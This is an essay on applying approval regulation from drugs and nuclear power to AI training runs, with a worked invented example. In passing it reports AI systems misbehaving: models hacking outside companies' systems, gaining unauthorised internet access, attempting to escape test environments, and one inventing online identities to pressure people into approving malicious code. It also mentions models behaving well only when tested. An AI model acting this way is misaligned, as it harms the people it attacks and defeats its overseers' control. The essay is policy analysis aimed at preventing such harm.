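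The condition about risks is the furthest from being met. Drug reviewers approve some cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer, and they have many patients' records to justify that shortcut. Nobody has comparable records linking a model's score on hacking exercises to real-world damage. In August 2026, even with full access to its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*. The company uses that term for a model that can attack well-defended systems without being told how.

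A drug trial involves hospitals, doctors and ethics committees, while an AI developer can test a checkpoint without telling anyone. Still, AI tests are easier for outsiders to observe than they were when Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024. Lorica reports that Anthropic has since given METR's researchers employee-like access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House and AI companies advocated similar steps across the industry in an accord. There are still very few such evaluators. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 people who examine banks for American government agencies.

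A regulator can detect the largest training runs because they need large data centres, whose owners know how much computing power their customers use. Undoing a violation is much harder. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons, according to *Certified Safe*. Inspectors could not recover a stolen model this way, because the thief can copy it, so limits on AI have to work before a theft.

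Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with a power to remove products already on sale, and Congress did not require review before sale until 1938. Governments could similarly start with reporting requirements for AI and learn from the reports. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach is risky if the first severe accident leaves no chance to recover.

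### Open safety questions with a deadline

The NRC can issue a construction permit before research on a safety feature is finished if the applicant has a plan to finish it in time. An AI regulator could likewise let pretraining begin while a developer is still building a safety feature, such as a monitor to detect attempts by the model to leave its test environment. The permit would state the unresolved safety question, the research plan and the point in the run by which the developer needs an answer.

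The NRC can set its deadline at the end of construction because a reactor being built holds no fuel, but a half-trained model may already be dangerous. In 2026 a Meta model still in development hacked an outside company's system after a testing contractor misconfigured the model's internet access. A training permit therefore needs earlier deadlines. The developer would have to settle questions about theft before it had a checkpoint worth stealing, and about containment before it gave tools to any checkpoint.

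Two companies have imposed conditions of this kind on themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller experiments gave more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of hacking risks. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that in November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from that month to January to protect the weights better and work on alignment, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. These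 are real hold points, but each company chose its own conditions and decides for itself whether it has met them.

Regulators have often failed to enforce such promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 on condition that the makers carry out further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. The deadline for keeping a promise therefore has to come before the developer gets something it wants, such as permission for the next stage of the training run.

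Justice Douglas's worry about momentum applies less to AI training. A developer can save a checkpoint, give the chips other work and resume later, while a reactor's owner pays interest on a plant that can do nothing else. Developers feel more pressure from their rivals. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A regulator that held every developer to the same deadlines would relieve some of that pressure.

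### Acceptance tests fixed in advance

An ITAAC specifies, before construction, exactly what a finished nuclear plant must do. The same approach would work well for an AI developer's containment and monitoring. OpenAI, for example, aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could write a similar standard into a permit and check it by staging break-out attempts.

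Tests of what a model can do go out of date much faster. When *Certified Safe* appeared two years ago, the best models already matched experts on the general-knowledge benchmark it called the most widely used. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that METR's older time-horizon benchmark has mostly saturated: the best models solve so many of its tasks that their scores hardly differ.

A test can also become too short. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that tasks that take a person longer also take AI agents more tokens. It compared the two on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, using the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each one. Testers who fix the token budget in advance therefore cut off the longest tasks first, and may underestimate a strong model. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that training may teach a model to behave well in tests and differently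 in use.

A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars can still fairly expect to know what it must prove. Before the training run, the regulator could fix the acceptable level of risk, the types of ability it will test and a minimum token budget. It could choose the exercises later and keep them secret. This gives the developer less certainty than a list of ITAAC. Passing the tests should not prevent the regulator from acting on a hazard they omitted, whereas passing partly does so at a nuclear plant's final hearing.

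### A safety factor on the forecast

Toxicologists can divide a dose by ten as a safety margin because milligrams are equal units. If a developer forecasts that a model will complete 45% of a set of hacking exercises, multiplying by ten for the same margin gives 450%, which is meaningless. Scales other than percentages have a similar problem. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

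The argument involves two links, one between a score and the skill the test measures, and another between that skill and the ability people care about. Lewis points out that loose links are enough for ranking. Someone who does better on a maths test is probably better at maths. But the links would have to be almost perfect before anyone could say that one person was 50% better.

A regulator can instead build the margin into the protections, by requiring security and monitoring good enough for a model clearly stronger than the one the developer expects. The margin's minimum size depends on measurement error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its capabilities index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval spans about half a year of progress. A smaller margin might not cover the uncertainty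 in measuring a finished model, and predicting a model's capabilities before training adds more uncertainty.

Any margin beyond that minimum is a guess. The FDA's factor of ten also began as a guess, but researchers have since compared animal and human results for many drugs. There are very few AI training runs and accidents to compare in this way. Even if ten large training runs ended without a disaster, the true disaster rate could be as high as 26%. The regulator could adjust its margin as developers published their forecasts and results. Until then, a guess is better than no margin, since a false alarm would mostly lead to extra security.

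### Staged exposure

A developer can copy the small steps of a drug trial by testing a checkpoint first without tools, then with tools on an isolated network. After training, it can give the model to a few employees, then to selected customers, and finally to the public. In June 2026 the US government approved the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 to a group of organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. At the government's request, another developer first released its new models to a small group of partners. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes both releases.

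Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in its own research to improve later models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a federal law. The wait helps only if people use it to look for problems, and it will miss harm that takes longer to appear, as the fialuridine pilot study did.

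Each stage also has to resemble the next one. Some proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model in its own research. Lorica doubts this would help much, because the public does not give the model access to a developer's research tools and training systems. A shorter trial with copies of those tools would be a better test.

Staging is the most promising of these tools, provided that security is strong enough. The developer only has to predict whether the next step is safe, which is much easier than predicting what the finished model will do. The main objection is that the model could be stolen. A volunteer in a drug trial cannot multiply the dose, but someone who steals a model can run many copies at once and train away its safeguards. Security therefore has to be at full strength from the first dangerous checkpoint, even while the developer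 keeps everything else at a small scale.

### A default clock and a power to hold

Under a rule like the FDA's, a developer would file its plan and could start after 30 days unless the regulator ordered a hold. The regulator could order one if the plan was dangerous or contained too little evidence to judge whether it was. The short wait suits an industry whose products last months. The NRC's review of the Kemmerer reactor took 18 months, which was considered fast, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

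The weakness of approval by default is that an overworked office approves dangerous plans by staying silent. In 1938 Congress gave the FDA 60 days to object before a new drug went on sale. After thalidomide, it lengthened the period to 180 days and required the agency to approve each drug explicitly. Congress made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016, and EPA then usually missed its deadline. A training law could use both methods, with approval by default for runs only a small step beyond a model the regulator had already examined and explicit approval for larger steps.

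A power to hold can be blunt without a proper procedure, as an incident in June 2026 shows. An American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted selected partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

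The government acted quickly, but it had no application to examine and no published standard for the company to meet. It had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed it. An AI regulator would need a power as narrow as the FDA's clinical hold, which would let it stop one run or one use of a model and require it to give its reasons.

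### Duties triggered at a set volume

European chemical companies must supply more tests as they make more of a chemical. Compute thresholds apply this idea to AI, but they work only if danger grows with the quantity the law measures. Compute is no longer a good measure of danger. OpenAI's alternative, a limit on perplexity, doesn't account for progress made after pretraining.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast as the best open-weight score did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If developers of closed models could do as well, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they could, particularly once a cap gave them a reason to put everything into later training.

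A law could apply whichever of several triggers came first, such as the total compute for all stages of training, the expected loss, or the test scores of the developer's previous model. This would catch more of the dangerous runs but also raise more false alarms. That tradeoff is acceptable only if crossing a trigger leads to a short review rather than months of delay.

### Reopening a permit on new information

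A training permit should follow drug trial rules, which require fast reports of unexpected harm, rather than environmental law, which rarely reopens a finished decision. The developer would report any checkpoint outside its tolerance range, any theft, and any attempt by the model to escape its test environment. The regulator could then change the permit's conditions.

OpenAI has reopened its own decisions in this way. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. It had previously required such monitoring only for reinforcement learning and evaluations. Lorica reports that in September another internal model got limited internet access through a misconfigured network, and that OpenAI again suspended part of its training while it improved its protections.

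A developer that must report problems has a reason not to look for them. The permit can partly address this by requiring tests at fixed points in the training run and letting outside evaluators see the results as they arrive. Legal protection for employees who report problems would also help. The regulator should approve training, internal use and release separately, so that it can still withhold a later approval when a problem is reported.

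### Limits on later changes to the rules

The backfit rule prevents the NRC from imposing improvements on an approved reactor without showing that they are worth the cost. An AI developer could ask for the same protection during a training run, so that the rules did not change partway through. An apparent drawback is that people are learning about the dangers of AI quickly, and the regulator would be stuck with last year's understanding.

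The AI industry's short product cycles largely solve this problem. A reactor may need protection from rule changes for decades, but a training run lasts months, so Congress could keep the rules constant during each run and apply any new ones to the next.

Much would depend on the exceptions. The backfit rule has a broad one for adequate protection. Anthropic's leaked draft bill set a much harder test for blocking a model's release or use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government would have to find a foreseeable and imminent risk, on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If a regulator needed such a finding to tighten a training permit, it could almost never do so, because a half-trained model in a sealed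 data centre rarely poses an imminent risk.

### Worst-case analysis

The White House dropped its rule requiring agencies to describe the worst case, because an analyst can always imagine something worse. With AI, the analyst can imagine human extinction. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrifying imagined outcome should not by itself lead to the most restrictive response, and that the analysis must include what people would do to limit the damage.

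The FAA makes better use of a worst case when it assumes that a rocket has failed and sets the standard for the abort system accordingly. An AI regulator could assume that a thief had taken the best checkpoint and that its capabilities were at the top of the forecast range. The developer would then have to describe what the thief could do, how soon anyone would notice and how quickly victims could defend themselves. The regulator would use the answers to set the required level of security, but they would not by themselves justify refusing the permit.

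These things are easier to estimate than they were before July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that summer. An analyst can now start from what those models did and how long people took to stop them. This method is still weak for finding a danger nobody has thought of.

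| Tool | Use in a training run | What it needs | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions with a deadline | Start while work on a named safeguard continues | An answer before the first dangerous checkpoint | Useful with early deadlines |
| Acceptance tests fixed in advance | Prove that containment and monitoring work | Tests that stay valid throughout the run | Good for security, poor for capabilities |
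| Safety factor | Build protections for a stronger model than expected | A record of forecast errors | A guess for now |
| Staged exposure | Increase tools, users and uses in steps | Full security from the first dangerous checkpoint | The most promising |
| Default clock with a power to hold | Start after 30 days unless the regulator objects | Enough expert staff | Good for small steps |
| Duties at a set volume | Pick out the runs to review | A quantity that tracks danger | A useful filter that ages quickly |
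| Reopening on new information | Change the conditions after a surprise | Outsiders who see the results | Strong |
| Limits on later changes | Fix the rules for one run | A broad exception for safety | Acceptable for a single run |
| Worst-case analysis | Set the level of security | Evidence from real incidents | Good for designing protections, poor for refusing permits |

### An invented training run

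The company, law and numbers in this example are invented. A developer plans an 80-day run that will use 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost $400 million. The law requires review of any run above 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, counting pretraining and reinforcement learning together. The developer files its plan, and the regulator has 30 days to object.

In the plan, the developer forecasts that the finished model will complete 45% of 200 hacking exercises on a sealed network, with a tolerance range of 35% to 55%. The regulator concludes that a thief who stole a model at the top of that range could attack hospitals and small utilities. It therefore requires enough security to stop organised criminals. To add a margin, it accepts that security only for scores up to 60%.

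The regulator lets the training run begin before the monitor for break-out attempts is ready. The permit gives the developer until day 40 to show that the monitor can catch 95 of 100 staged attempts within 30 minutes, and on day 38 it catches 97.

The first checkpoint, on day 20, scores 11% against a forecast of 10%. The forecast for day 40 is 22%, with a range of 15% to 29%, but the model completes 36% of the exercises and the run stops automatically. With 200 exercises, chance would usually move the score by no more than about six points either way.

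The developer repeats the test with five times as many tokens, and the score rises only to 37%, so the original token budget had hidden very little. It then revises its forecast by comparing odds, which are the share of exercises the model completes divided by the share it fails:

forecast odds = 22 ÷ 78 = 0.28

measured odds = 36 ÷ 64 = 0.56

The measured odds are twice the forecast. If they stay twice as high, the final score will be 62% instead of 45%. If the gap narrows and the odds end at 1.4 times the forecast, the score will be 53%. If the gap keeps widening at the same rate, the odds will end at four times the forecast and the score will be 77%.

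| Point in the run | Original forecast (range) | Revised forecast (range) | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day 20 | 10% (6–14%) | – | 11% |
| Day 40 | 22% (15–29%) | – | 36% |
| Day 60 of training | 35% (27–43%) | 52% (43–60%) | 55% |
| Finished | 45% (35–55%) | 62% (53–77%) | 66% |

The revised forecast is above the 60% that the existing security can support. The regulator repeats its worst-case analysis for a model at 77% and now expects a thief to threaten well-defended networks. It allows the run to continue on four new conditions:

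1. The developer isolates the data centre from its other networks, and two people must approve any copy of the weights.
2. It tests a checkpoint every 10 days instead of every 20.
3. It stops again if any score is above the revised range.
4. It waits 14 days after training before using the model in its own research.

During the pause, one official also wants to add a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, because of a paper published that week. The rules for this run can change only if adequate protection requires it, and nothing suggests that this model is unusually good at biology, so the test has to wait for the next run. If the official is right, the limit on later changes will have caused regulators to miss a hazard.

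The pause lasts 12 days. At $5 million a day, it costs up to $60 million, or 15% of the budget, but less if the developer uses the chips for other work. The later scores fall within the revised ranges, and the developer releases the model to selected customers first.

The same alarm could have been false. Suppose the developer had found that its training data contained the solutions to 40 of the exercises, and that the model had completed all 40. The model would then have completed 32 of the other 160, or 20%, close to the original forecast. A three-day pause to find this out would have cost up to $15 million.

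The permit in this example would miss anything the hacking exercises did not measure. In a 2026 AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. A model can do that without breaking into anything, so a regulator would also need testers who were free to look for any kind of problem.

### Who pays the testers, and whom do they serve?

An AI regulator would depend heavily on the companies it regulated, because they understand the models best, pay the highest salaries and control the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay the independent evaluators who examined them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Lorica compares this to banks paying credit rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An evaluator can lose future business by being strict, even if its fee does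 not depend on the results. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the regulator could choose the evaluators and pay them from it.

Companies can also influence the law before there is anything to evaluate. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who wrote that the draft translated the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety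 backlash*, reports that Anthropic then said it would revise the bill. The public criticism had some effect, but the draft became public only because someone leaked it.

Carpenter and Ezell describe an incentive that works against the capture of drug regulators. A drug company makes most of its profit from new products, so it wants the regulator's trust for the next application as well as the current one. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months should have an even stronger incentive. But a company has little reason to earn the trust of a regulator that always approves, so the incentive protects the public only while the regulator is willing to refuse.

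### Would permits protect the largest companies?

Established developers can afford compliance more easily than newcomers. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. A large company can also spread the cost of lawyers, secure buildings and evaluators over more customers. A high licensing threshold exempts most start-ups, but not newcomers that want to compete at the frontier.

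Approval regulation may also work better when there are few firms. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that it depends partly on an industry being small enough for a regulator to watch. The regulator would therefore have a reason to welcome the concentration its own rules encouraged, because fewer firms are easier to oversee. Congress could reduce large firms' advantage by paying for shared testing facilities and secure data centres that smaller developers could use. It could not remove that advantage entirely, because safeguards good enough for a dangerous model are expensive for everyone.

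### Training outside the regulator's reach

One country's permit requirement does not stop a developer from training a model in another. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter much more for AI than for drugs, because an unsafe model can do harm far from where it was trained. Strict rules could also drive developers and data centres to more lenient countries. The history of drug regulation is mildly reassuring. European countries once demanded less evidence than the United States, but they raised their standards and did not force American standards down.

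But drug companies had a strong reason to meet American rules, because they wanted to sell in the United States. A government that trains a model for its own army or spies has no such reason. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants America to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it seeks a safety agreement with China.

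This objection is strongest against tools that delay training. If a regulator holds up every domestic run by six months, foreign competitors have six more months to catch up. The objection is much weaker against security requirements, because stealing a finished American model is one of the cheapest ways for a foreign competitor to catch up. A permit that makes theft harder could therefore protect a country's lead even if no other country requires one, as long as reviews are short.
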